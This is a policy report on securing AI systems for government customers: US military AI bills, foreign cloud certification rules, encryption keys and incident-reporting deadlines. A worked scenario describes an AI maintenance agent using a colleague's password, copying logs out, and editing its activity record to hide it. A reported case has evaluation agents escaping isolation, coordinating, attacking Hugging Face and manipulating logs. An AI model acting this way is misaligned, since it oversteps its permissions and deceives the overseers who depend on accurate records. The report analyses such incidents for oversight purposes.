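The administration pushed national-security agencies to move faster on AI while Congress was asking for more security. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies developing the most advanced AI.

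The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procurement processes so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The new processes were due eight months before the section 1533 framework, and Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the two efforts would fit together. The Pentagon could buy models quickly under one set of rules and then assess them under another.

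Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. Because of Hegseth's memo, Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to give more weight to speed, and they urge Congress to check that the department takes threats such as tampering seriously.

### Two bills on incidents and access

Two Senate proposals would require suppliers to report the theft of their models. The Pentagon would not necessarily learn of a recent theft through the framework or the assessments.

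Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June. It would require contracts with developers and providers of designated frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to include a duty to report incidents, including:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive systems or information, for instance through an employee;
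- a compromised supplier of software, hardware, data or cloud services;
- poisoned training data, or tampering with safety filters or updates;
- a serious vulnerability or backdoor;
- worrying behaviour that the developer hadn't previously disclosed, such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorization.

The provision on weights would also cover a model that, on its own initiative, tries to copy its weights out or break into the systems that hold them, even if the attempt fails. Companies would have 72 hours to report the first four kinds of incident and seven days for the last two.

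It isn't clear how this reporting requirement would apply to safety testing. Developers sometimes give a model an apparent opportunity to steal its own weights, to find out whether it will. If the model tries to take a dummy file, the developer has learned something important, but no real weights were at risk. The bill would require the department to publish guidance with examples within 90 days of enactment. But new contracts would need the reporting clause after 30 days, so a company could spend two months guessing what to report.

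The bill would also require the Pentagon to get written approval from a very senior official before deploying AI for high-consequence uses, and would bar it from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to other conditions. They would have to describe their security practices, say who has access to model weights and training, and disclose past incidents and worrying behaviour. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. The reporting deadlines would match those in S. 4656. The department would issue voluntary guidance.

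A list of people with access to the weights can go out of date in a week, as engineers join, leave and change teams. A company would probably need software that compares the list with its actual access permissions, like the automated checks in FedRAMP 20x. If the company found an account that should have been closed two months earlier, it would have to correct the list before certifying it.

The two bills would cover different companies. A start-up with a $20 million contract would fall below the Banks-Gillibrand threshold, even if its model was as capable as a larger rival's. S. 4656 would cover the start-up if the Secretary designated its model, but if the Secretary designated no models, it would cover no companies. In 2025, the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, but a company may receive much less than its contract's ceiling. Regulations under the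 Banks-Gillibrand bill would need to specify whether the threshold applies to the ceiling or the amount received.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress often passes defence proposals by adding them to the annual authorization act. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for fiscal 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. Its joint explanatory statement suggests that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on it. This text is still a bill, so a developer should search the final act for the reporting duties in S. 4656 and the Banks-Gillibrand proposal before assuming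 that either has lapsed.

Section 234 of the December text would set up a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organisation's systems for sensitive data and check who can open it. At the depot, such a tool might find a restricted drawing in a folder the assistant reads for every user. The pilot could help with the marking problem contractors complained about, because the tools wouldn't depend on a mechanic noticing what a document contains.

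Developers should also watch the intellectual property provisions. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to sections in both earlier versions of the act that would presume the government has broad rights in whatever a contractor delivers. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to prove it was entitled to them. If the final act keeps this language, a developer should find out whether model weights delivered to a classified network count as a deliverable, and settle the rights to them in the contract before delivery.

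### One strict standard, or room for small suppliers

The argument for a single strict military standard is that an attacker needs only one weak supplier. A model's original weights are equally valuable to a thief whether the developer sells to the whole army or to one depot. A single standard would also save suppliers from answering different questions for each military service. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's requirements to influence AI security well beyond defence, because the department buys so much.

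Somebody also has to check that companies meet a strict standard. Fuentes and colleagues cite a $4.6 million settlement over inflated self-assessment scores, and reports from industry that outside assessors had been finding breaches of export controls that companies didn't know about. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defends their work as "the converse of bureaucracy". It has an interest in saying so, but the settlement is good evidence that some companies overstate their own security.

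However, the high fixed costs of outside certification hit small companies hardest. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800 (cited in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). A company with 12 employees that adapts models for repair depots might stop selling to the army. The department would then depend even more on a few large developers, and would have fewer alternatives if it fell out with one of them. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also argues that an assessment records a company's security on a single day, and that CMMC does not cover the protection of factory machinery.

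The cost argument for suspending the assessments is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Fuentes and colleagues put the assessment itself at about $105,000, and a small company's first-year cost of meeting the underlying requirements at $148,200. Suspending the assessments therefore saves about two-fifths of a $253,200 bill. The company must still meet the requirements, which are the larger expense, but nobody independent confirms that it has. Davies's point about timing is a good reason to check more often, perhaps with automated evidence as FedRAMP does, rather than rely on the company's word.

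Section 1513 offers a solution because it requires protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The 12-person company uses someone else's model through a host and never holds the original weights. It needs to protect the depot's documents, and could do so mostly with controls inherited from the host. The strictest rules, with outside assessors, would apply to the developers of the most capable models, most of which are large companies that could afford them.

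A start-up that trains a highly capable model of its own would still struggle to meet the security standard. The department couldn't safely exempt it, because a model stolen from the start-up would be as capable as one stolen from a large rival. The department could instead help pay for the security, or let the start-up keep its weights in a facility that already meets the standard. Either option would cost the department money, and it will have to address that cost when it writes the framework, because section 1513 requires the framework to identify its funding.

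## Serving governments outside the United States

Suppose the developer behind the letter assistant wants to sell it to benefits ministries in London, Berlin, Paris and Canberra. Its FedRAMP certification won't qualify it for any of them, because each country checks cloud services in its own way. The technical requirements overlap a good deal, but the countries differ more over who does the checking, whether the rules are binding, and whether it matters that the developer is American.

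| Country | What the ministry may ask for | Who assesses it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A Cyber Essentials certificate; compliance with the AI security code | A certification body checks the company, and the ministry judges the product | The certificate is, for many contracts; the code is voluntary |
| Germany | A C5 attestation | An independent auditor | Only where a law or contract requires it, as in health care |
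| France | A host with SecNumCloud qualification | An approved assessment body, then the national cybersecurity agency | Yes, for certain sensitive state data |
| Australia | An IRAP assessment, and a host that is certified or checked for foreign ownership | An endorsed assessor, then the agency | Yes, for most departments and agencies |

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI-specific security rules are voluntary, and its compulsory ones have little to do with AI.

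The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. To comply, a developer must protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk and guard its API against attack, for example by limiting how fast customers can query it. It must also publish fingerprints of any model files it hands over and document where and how it obtained its public training data. The letter assistant's integrator must re-run tests on the model before using it and warn users before changing it.

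These duties address stolen weights and poisoned data, which FedRAMP certification may not cover. But the code doesn't specify how capable a thief the developer should be able to stop, so a leading laboratory and a start-up with two security engineers could both call their protection proportionate.

The government wrote the code partly as a draft for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), known as EN 304 223, keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline doesn't bind developers. The standard is useful to a ministry mainly as a numbered text to put into a contract.

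A ministry using the ETSI standard has to check which provisions are requirements and which are recommendations. Under one provision, a developer "should" treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. In ETSI's usage, "should" marks a recommendation, so a ministry that wants the tests repeated has to write its own requirement. It also needs a way to check compliance. ETSI's companion specification for this, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The UK government plans to update its own code to match the standard.

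**Cyber Essentials** is much more basic. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. A company fills in a questionnaire, an independent certification body verifies the answers, and the certificate lasts a year. Small companies pay roughly £300 to £500 plus tax. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on vulnerability testing.

Under the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), central government and NHS bodies must require the certificate, or proof of equivalent controls, for contracts that carry certain risks. These include contracts where a supplier handles citizens' personal information or provides systems for data at OFFICIAL, the lowest of the three British classification levels. A contract for the letter assistant would involve both. According to the policy, the scheme doesn't assure the supplier's products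 and isn't designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate for its office computers even if its model followed instructions hidden in a claimant's file.

Most ministries would look for the assistant on G-Cloud, the UK government's cloud marketplace. The current version opened on 6 August 2026 with more than 4,000 suppliers, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *G-Cloud 15*. Earlier versions exempted suppliers from Cyber Essentials. According to Barton's *G-Cloud 15 (G15) Framework*, certification is now mandatory across the marketplace, and companies that sell hosting need Cyber Essentials Plus. Software suppliers must also ensure that subcontractors who process personal or OFFICIAL data are certified.

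Suppliers have 12 months from the framework's award to produce the evidence, so a listed company might not have a certificate until well into 2027. Under procurement policy, a supplier still needs a certificate or its equivalent by the time it receives data. An official should therefore ask to see one or the other before loading claimants' files, even if the supplier is listed.

Security counted for little in deciding which software companies got onto G-Cloud. The tender notice, Crown Commercial Service's *G-Cloud 15* (2025), gave price 80% of the marks for software. Asset protection, penetration testing and data sanitisation (wiping data beyond recovery) got 2.5% each. A ministry has to do the serious checking in its own contract, where it can add an optional schedule that requires the supplier to prove its security or another that lets the ministry inspect it. A ministry that buys without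 a competition must choose the cheapest service that meets its stated requirements. If it wants the developer to follow the ETSI standard, it has to say so in those requirements, before it sees the prices.

The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) leaves each department accountable for the risk its suppliers create. A new central unit will negotiate security terms with the largest suppliers. If these include a major AI developer or its cloud host, this might spare departments some of the work.

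A British ministry may send OFFICIAL data abroad if it has satisfactory legal, data-protection and security arrangements. The UK government's *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* (2025) says that a supplier's home country will sometimes be able to demand data from it, and calls this "normal and not specific to Cloud services". The ministry has to take legal advice on this risk and may be able to address it in the contract. It therefore has to assess a supplier's American ownership, but that ownership is seldom a reason to reject the service outright.

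### Germany's C5 attestation

The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, publishes the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5). An independent auditor examines a cloud service against the catalogue and issues an attestation. In a Type 2 attestation, the auditor confirms that the controls worked over a period, as in the SOC 2 Type II reports that FedRAMP accepts for Class A.

Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* (2026) describes the current edition of the catalogue, C5:2026, as "non-binding", but other laws can make it compulsory. Rödl & Partner (2025) report that German health care has required a Type 2 attestation since 1 July 2025. A hospital that wanted the letter assistant would need to see one. The benefits ministry would have to check whether its own rules require C5, but could write it into the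 contract even if they don't.

The BSI published the new edition of its cloud criteria catalogue in April 2026. It has 168 criteria in 17 domains, including new ones on lists of software components, the separation of customers from each other, and encryption that could withstand a quantum computer. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*, the new edition applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. Audits that begin earlier can still use the 2020 edition, so an official who receives an attestation next autumn should check which edition it names.

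Foreign-owned providers can obtain a C5 attestation. The BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue* mentions attestations for national, European and global providers. Germany deals with foreign dependence in a separate set of criteria, C3A, which builds on C5. In *BSI C3A cloud sovereignty measurable for the first time*, KPMG expects public authorities to use C3A when they choose providers, and thinks it could become a de facto market standard. For now, a ministry can assess whether an assistant is secure without also considering who owns its provider.

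### France and the foreign parent

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, qualifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud. An assessment body audits the service using ANSSI's evaluation framework, and ANSSI decides whether to qualify it. Providers then face annual audits and a full review every three years, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*.

The current requirements are in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). DC2S's *How to host a SecNumCloud infrastructure in a data center* summarises the ones that cause the most trouble for American companies. The provider must store and process customers' data in the EU, run the service from there, have its head office there, and be mostly European-owned. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a cap that keeps non-EU shareholders below 25%.

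Suppose the American developer sets up a subsidiary in Lyon that rents a French data centre, hires French engineers and passes every technical test. Its ownership could still matter, because two American laws reach it through its parent. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners outside the United States. The parent could receive such an order and instruct the subsidiary to comply. Encryption wouldn't prevent this if the subsidiary held the keys. A penetration test wouldn't detect the risk, because complying with the order doesn't involve a break-in.

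An American developer can still serve French ministries if it lets someone else run its model. S3NS, a Thales company that uses Google's cloud technology, has obtained SecNumCloud qualification. Cloud Temple's *SecNumCloud standard 3.2* explains that a software company whose product runs on a qualified host can also seek qualification for the software alone. However, Cloud Temple also says that companies dependent on non-European owners can't qualify themselves. For the letter assistant, a qualified French host would most likely hold a copy of the weights, and the developer would never see a prompt. As on a classified American network, the developer would have to trust the host to watch for misuse and guard the weights. If the model is open-weight, the ministry and its host don't need the developer's cooperation.

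The rule now has legal force for some data. A French law of May 2024 requires protection against access by foreign authorities when the state puts particularly sensitive data in a private company's cloud. A decree of 14 April 2026 implemented the law. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* says the state must now use qualified services to host "certain sensitive data". A year earlier, ITIF had described the qualification as mandatory for public procurement, which is broader than what the decree requires. The benefits ministry would have to decide whether claimants' medical and income records are sensitive enough to be covered, but its published rules and blank letter templates plainly aren't.

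### One European scheme, eventually

German attestation and French qualification require separate work, and the EU has spent years trying to agree on a common certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS. The hardest question has been whether to copy the French ownership rules. *Cloud*, from the French data-protection regulator CNIL, calls for "immunity" from non-European laws as an optional part of the scheme, so that buyers with very sensitive data could ask for it. The BSI has aligned C5:2026 with the scheme's middle level, Substantial, which should make it easier to move from one to the other later.

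On 3 June 2026 the European Commission went further and proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for cloud sovereignty, with "immediate and material implications" for large American cloud companies. The proposal would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). It would also establish an "open source first" principle for procurement, which could help developers of open-weight models if European officials count a model as open source when its training data is secret. GSA did not go that far in its exceptions for open models.

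None of this binds a ministry yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the text, and they may change it substantially. One obvious fix would be to define "sovereignty", which the text never does, as Szczepanski (2026) points out in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*. A developer can use the four levels to work out where its service might fall, but restructuring a European subsidiary around them would be rash.

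### Australia

Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets out what government bodies must do to protect people, information and resources. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, the PSPF is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which means most departments and agencies. As with FISMA in the United States, the duty falls on the agency, and the requirements reach the developer as conditions of sale.

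The agency will normally want an assessment under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, endorses the program's independent assessors. An assessor compares the service with the controls in the directorate's Information Security Manual, as OakAttest's *The IRAP Common Assessment Framework, explained* describes. The agency, not the assessor, then reads the report and decides whether to accept the risk, much as an American authorizing official does.

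Cloud providers need a new IRAP assessment within 24 months, according to Cybernion's *Maintaining IRAP Posture between Assessments* (2026), but the Information Security Manual (ISM) changes every quarter. *ISM June 2026 changes* (Vikash, 2026) reports that the June edition added controls for AI. An assessor who finished in March 2026 wouldn't have checked those controls, even though the report could stay current until early 2028. An agency buying the letter assistant should ask which edition the assessor used and have the developer respond separately to the new AI controls.

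In October 2025, the Department of Home Affairs also published advice, in its *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025), on using OFFICIAL information with generative AI tools. King & Wood Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* explains that agencies may allow this, but must limit staff to products whose host has been either certified under the government's Hosting Certification Framework or assessed for foreign ownership and control. An American host is therefore assessed, whereas in France it would be ineligible for the qualification.

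The hosting rules may change. The 2026 edition of the PSPF, issued on 1 July, requires training on AI use and "enables future reforms to the Hosting Certification Framework" (Department of Home Affairs, 2026). Before signing a long lease with an Australian host, a developer should ask whether the host's certificate would remain valid after those reforms.

The government has also tried to reduce some of the demand for the newest models. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports on a 2026 advisory telling agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to defend their networks and should fix neglected fundamentals first.

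### Who may hold the keys

Whoever holds the encryption keys can read the stored conversations, or can be compelled to. NSA guidance for cloud customers describes a range of options, from keys that the cloud provider creates and manages, with little customer control, to a key system that the customer runs outside the provider's cloud.

American civilian rules don't determine who holds the encryption keys. FedRAMP asks providers to list their encryption modules and expects validated ones for sensitive data, but this mainly concerns the quality of the encryption. An agency that wants to hold its own keys has to choose a service that allows it.

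British guidance is similar. The UK government's *Principles for securing personal data in government services* calls for encryption of stored data, with a second layer for the most sensitive, and doesn't specify who keeps the keys. NHS Digital's *Appendix A detailed advice and guidance* is stricter. It says the body responsible for the data should manage the keys, though it may keep them in a secure hardware module that the cloud supplier provides. In Germany, the number of C5 controls on key management has risen from two to 14, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, so auditors will examine providers' key management much more closely.

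France addresses the problem through ownership rules, so a qualified provider should be beyond the reach of an American order even if it holds the encryption keys. Australia's rule for generative AI also concerns the host, and leaves the agency to consider the keys when it authorises the system.

Customer-held keys would largely protect an archive of old letters from a foreign disclosure order, because the provider would store only encrypted files and have nothing readable to hand over. They protect a chatbot much less, because the model can't process encrypted prompts. The servers have to decrypt each claimant's file while the assistant drafts the letter, regardless of who holds the key to the stored copy. Confidential computing, which isolates data inside the processor while a program uses it, reduces this exposure, and C5:2026 has criteria for it. But someone still has to verify that the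 isolation works on the chips that run the model. Until then, a ministry can't rely on holding its own keys as full protection against such an order.

### How much evidence carries over

A developer can reuse most of the technical evidence it prepared for FedRAMP, since its architecture diagrams, penetration-test reports, access logs and staff-training records would also help an IRAP assessor or a C5 auditor. It can reuse almost none of its certificates, because the assessor or auditor would still make an independent judgement against a different catalogue of controls.

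ISO 27001, the best-known international security standard, doesn't automatically satisfy Britain's far simpler Cyber Essentials, because an ISO 27001 audit often leaves out some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. A supplier on G-Cloud needs the Cyber Essentials certificate, but elsewhere it may prove by other means that it has equivalent controls, and could use evidence from FedRAMP to do so.

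The schemes also have different renewal schedules. Over two years, a company selling in all four countries would renew Cyber Essentials twice and need one new IRAP assessment, while its French host would go through two annual audits. There would also be C5 audits, and FedRAMP requires an assessment to be no more than three months old at application. A developer could save money by scheduling one thorough penetration test a year, shortly before the most demanding assessment, and giving every assessor the same report.

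The ETSI standard could eventually reduce the work on AI-specific controls, since a developer could give a British and a German ministry the same file showing how it protects its weights and tracks its training data. But a developer can't answer the French question about ownership with better documentation.

### Security, or help for local firms?

Critics say sovereignty rules keep out competitors in the name of security. ITIF calls SecNumCloud one of Europe's most protectionist digital regulations, because its ownership cap effectively bars foreign providers however good their security is. European providers would welcome the business. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* says their combined market share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. The Commission's figure for 2017 is about 29%, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but by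 either figure they already held only a minority of their home market. The Commission presents a security measure and an industrial policy in the same package, so it's reasonable to wonder which one shaped the details.

The rules could also make services worse. Raconteur warns that public bodies might end up with certified providers that can't run serious AI workloads. British guidance notes that cloud companies don't put their newest AI chips in every region, and that a ministry with everything in one region could lose it all in one outage. A ministry limited to a few qualified hosts might also wait longer for a model that better resists hidden instructions. The ownership rule would then protect claimants from an American court but leave them more exposed to anyone who can upload a document containing such instructions.

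The supporters' case is narrower and, for certain data, convincing. Foreign governments have the legal power to order disclosure. Many of these orders are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often American agencies have used them to read European government files, and a ministry can't wait for proof. Ownership also affects availability. In June, an American export-control directive led AWS to withdraw Claude Fable 5. A ministry using that model would have lost access because of a decision made in Washington, even though the servers were working normally.

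ANSSI was willing to qualify S3NS, a service built on Google's technology, once a French company controlled it. This suggests the ownership rule isn't simply protectionist, though the evidence isn't conclusive because a French company is also paid for that control. A rule that directly tested whether a foreign parent could reach the data would be fairer than a limit on shareholdings. Customer-held keys might pass such a test for stored files, but it is hard to design an equivalent technical test for a model that has to read the files. The ownership rule is therefore easier to defend for AI than for ordinary storage.

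That defence works only for information that a foreign government might want and shouldn't have. The French decree is limited to sensitive state data, and the benefits ministry could make the same distinction within one product by keeping claimants' files on a qualified host and sending questions about the published rules to whichever service answers them best. Requiring European-owned clouds for everything a ministry does would increase local firms' revenue far more than it would improve security.

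## Reporting incidents

A developer that serves the US, German and Australian governments may owe each of them a different report about the same break-in, or may owe one of them nothing. The deadlines range from one hour to 15 days. Most of the difficulty is in classifying the incident, because a company that misjudges what kind of event it is dealing with can miss every deadline.

### From detection to correction

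The work has five steps, which overlap in practice:

1. **Detect the event.** The first sign may be an alarm, an odd entry in an access log or a complaint from a customer, and people often explain it away. In July 2026, Nextgov reported that reviewers had twice ruled an intrusion into a Department of Homeland Security network a false positive before anyone confirmed the breach. A developer should record who dismissed an alarm and why, so that the next analyst can reopen the question.
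2. **Decide which definitions it meets.** The developer goes through its contracts and the relevant laws one at a time and writes down when it reached each decision. An engineer and a lawyer usually have to do this together, because the engineer knows what happened and the lawyer knows what the words cover.
3. **Notify.** A first notice can be short. It needs to describe what the developer knows, whose data is at risk and when the next update will come. Waiting for a complete account is a good way to miss a one-hour deadline.
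4. **Preserve evidence.** This should start as soon as the event looks real. For an AI system, the evidence includes the exact model version, its instructions and settings, and a record of every tool it used.
5. **Correct the fault and test the correction.** The developer closes the route, checks that it stays closed, and tells the agency what changed so that the authorizing official can reconsider the risk.

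Contracts can help with the fourth step. The GSA AI clause requires a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps, and according to Zava, this summary must include an administrative audit trail. Zava recommends pulling one summary during the pilot to see what is missing. Recording needs to be in place before a break-in happens.

### Why the definition matters more than the deadline

Incidents at the developer of the letter assistant could include the theft of an engineer's password, a leaked log of claimants' prompts, and an unauthorised action by an AI agent.

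A stolen password may be reportable under FedRAMP even if the thief never uses it. The U.S. Code's definition of an incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" information or a system, or a breach of security policy. The theft of a password that opens the certified service could meet that definition. It would not meet the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which covers much more serious events.

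The leaked log is plainly a FedRAMP incident if it came from the certified service, and also a defence incident if it held restricted army drawings. The unauthorised agent is harder to classify. If it touched no government data and no certified system, the federal rules may not apply, however alarming its behaviour, but SB 53 might.

GSA changed the trigger for reporting between June and September. In June, it proposed that contractors report within 72 hours any "incident" affecting companies that handle government data, and that they keep logs and report to CISA, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. The September clause keeps the 72-hour deadline, but *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the trigger as a material violation of the clause.

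The two triggers can lead to opposite results. Suppose an attacker uses an unknown software flaw to copy claimants' letters from an integrator that has followed every term of its contract. The June wording would have required a report, but under the September wording the integrator can argue that it doesn't have to report because it violated nothing. FedRAMP's rules would usually require a report anyway, but an agency that buys an uncertified product should require incident reporting in its own order.

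| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA AI clause: violations | A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer |
| GSA AI clause: model changes | A material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less truthful | 7 calendar days after identifying it | The agency |
| GSA guide on controlled unclassified information | An incident on a contractor's own systems that hold this information | 1 hour | GSA |
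| FedRAMP | Actual or imminent harm to federal data or the certified service | 1 hour after identifying it | Agency customers, FedRAMP and, for most attacks, CISA |
| Defence contracts | A cyber incident affecting covered defence information, the systems that hold it or critical support | 72 hours after discovery | Defense Department |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
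| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | New York State |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The GSA guide dates from 5 January 2026 and applies to contractors that keep controlled information on their own networks. Skadden's *New GSA Guide Imposes Strict Cybersecurity Obligations on Government Contractors* (2026) notes that the guide also requires independent assessors and contains nine "showstopper" requirements. One hour is FedRAMP's long-standing reporting limit, but a developer moving to the Consolidated Rules should confirm the limit for its own certification. The EU code is voluntary, but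 developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, as one of four events: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result; a catastrophic risk materialises; the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a developer's best model without triggering SB 53, if nobody died or was injured as a result.

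The EU code would require the developer to report the same theft within five days. The theft would be a FedRAMP incident only if the thief took the copy from inside the certified service, and a defence incident only if the department's information or systems were at risk. The two Senate proposals on military AI would cover it directly.

Deadlines also differ in when they begin. Vincent reports that the Banks-Gillibrand proposal would give a company seven days to report a vulnerability after discovering that it was material. A slow assessment would therefore postpone the deadline. The GSA clause has a similar weakness. Its trigger for model changes, as Will quotes it, is a "material change that materially increases" bias or other faults, so a contractor could leave a change unreported by judging either the change or the increase to be immaterial.

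Reporting, which companies often complain is a burden, takes each contractor roughly three and a half hours a year by the Defense Department's own estimate. That estimate, summarised by PolicyRisk (2026), assumes about 16,200 reports a year from 1,971 contractors, or roughly eight each, at 25 minutes per report. It presumably leaves out the investigation, which takes far more work, but a competent company would investigate anyway.

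### An incident on a Monday morning

At 9:00 on Monday 8 March 2027, an engineer at the developer notices that an AI agent that maintains the company's servers has been using a colleague's password without permission. Since 12 February, it has been copying prompt logs from the certified service to an outside debugging company, apparently to find out why some answers were slow.

The logs contain 40 conversations from the army depot's assistant, including one about a restricted engine drawing, and letters to 3,000 claimants. The weights are safe and nobody has been hurt. The developer is large enough for the California and New York laws to apply, and it has signed the EU code.

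The FedRAMP deadline comes first, and the developer has until 10:00 to tell FedRAMP, the benefits agency, the army and CISA. The developer doesn't yet know how many people at the debugging company opened the logs, so it will say so and promise an update.

**The GSA AI clause** requires the integrator, which sold the assistant to the benefits agency, to report the incident. Service providers may have only the government data they need, and a debugging company didn't need claimants' letters, so this is probably a material violation. The integrator should tell the contracting officer by 9:00 on Thursday 11 March, which it can do only if the developer has told it in time. The agency's security staff will already have the FedRAMP notice, but the contracting officer may work in another office and not know about it.

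The defence rules also require a report by the same time on Thursday. The restricted drawing is covered information, and the department's definition of a compromise includes copying information to unauthorised media, even when software does the copying. If the developer reports on Thursday, it must preserve images of the affected systems until at least 9 June.

**The EU code** is less clear about whether the developer must report. If the developer considers this a serious cybersecurity breach, it must report by Saturday 13 March, five days after it learned of the model's role. No European customer lost anything, so the developer could reasonably decide that the breach does not count as serious, but it should record its reasons.

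On Monday, neither state law applies. At 15:00 on Wednesday, investigators find that the agent had edited its own activity record to hide the copying, which means it deceived its developer outside any test. Honest companies could disagree about the remaining question, which is whether this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Copying logs to fix slow answers is far from harm on that scale, but an agent that hides its actions from its monitors might do so again when more is at stake.

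If the developer decides on Wednesday afternoon that the definition applies, it must notify New York by 15:00 on Saturday. California's 15 days would end on 25 March, or on 23 March if counted from Monday's discovery, so 23 March is the safer deadline.

The GSA clause's seven-day rule covers changes to a model. This model hasn't changed, so the rule doesn't apply, even if the same model writes the claimants' letters. The model may have had the tendency to conceal its actions all along. The agency would want to know about a newly discovered weakness as much as a new one, so the contract should also require the developer to report weaknesses it discovers in an unchanged model.

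The service deletes logs after 30 days, so on Sunday 14 March it will delete the first ones the agent copied unless somebody suspends the deletion. Investigators need these logs and a second record that the agent couldn't edit, such as the cloud host's logs.

To correct the fault, the developer cancels the password, gets written confirmation that the debugging company has deleted its copies, and limits which systems the agent can open. It then gives the agent a similar task in a closed test to see whether it tries to get around the limit. The benefits agency has to decide whether to warn the 3,000 claimants. Federal agencies must also tell Congress about a major incident within seven days, but OMB has generally reserved the term "major incident" for personal-data breaches affecting at least 100,000 people or for other serious harm.

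### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score them.

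In a letter described in *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026), ten members of the House of Representatives said that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for a week. The news was public by 23 July, when FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke at an industry conference. According to Nextgov's headline, he told vendors who are slow to patch to stay out of government. Much of the detail came out only on 26 August, in an independent review that found the agents had also manipulated log files.

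The attack was serious, but it fits few of the definitions in the table. It came from a test, not from OpenAI's certified service, and nothing public suggests that it exposed federal data, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it to FedRAMP. The same reasoning applies to the defence rules. The GSA clause wasn't yet in force, and an attack on a third party that involved no government data probably wouldn't have violated it anyway.

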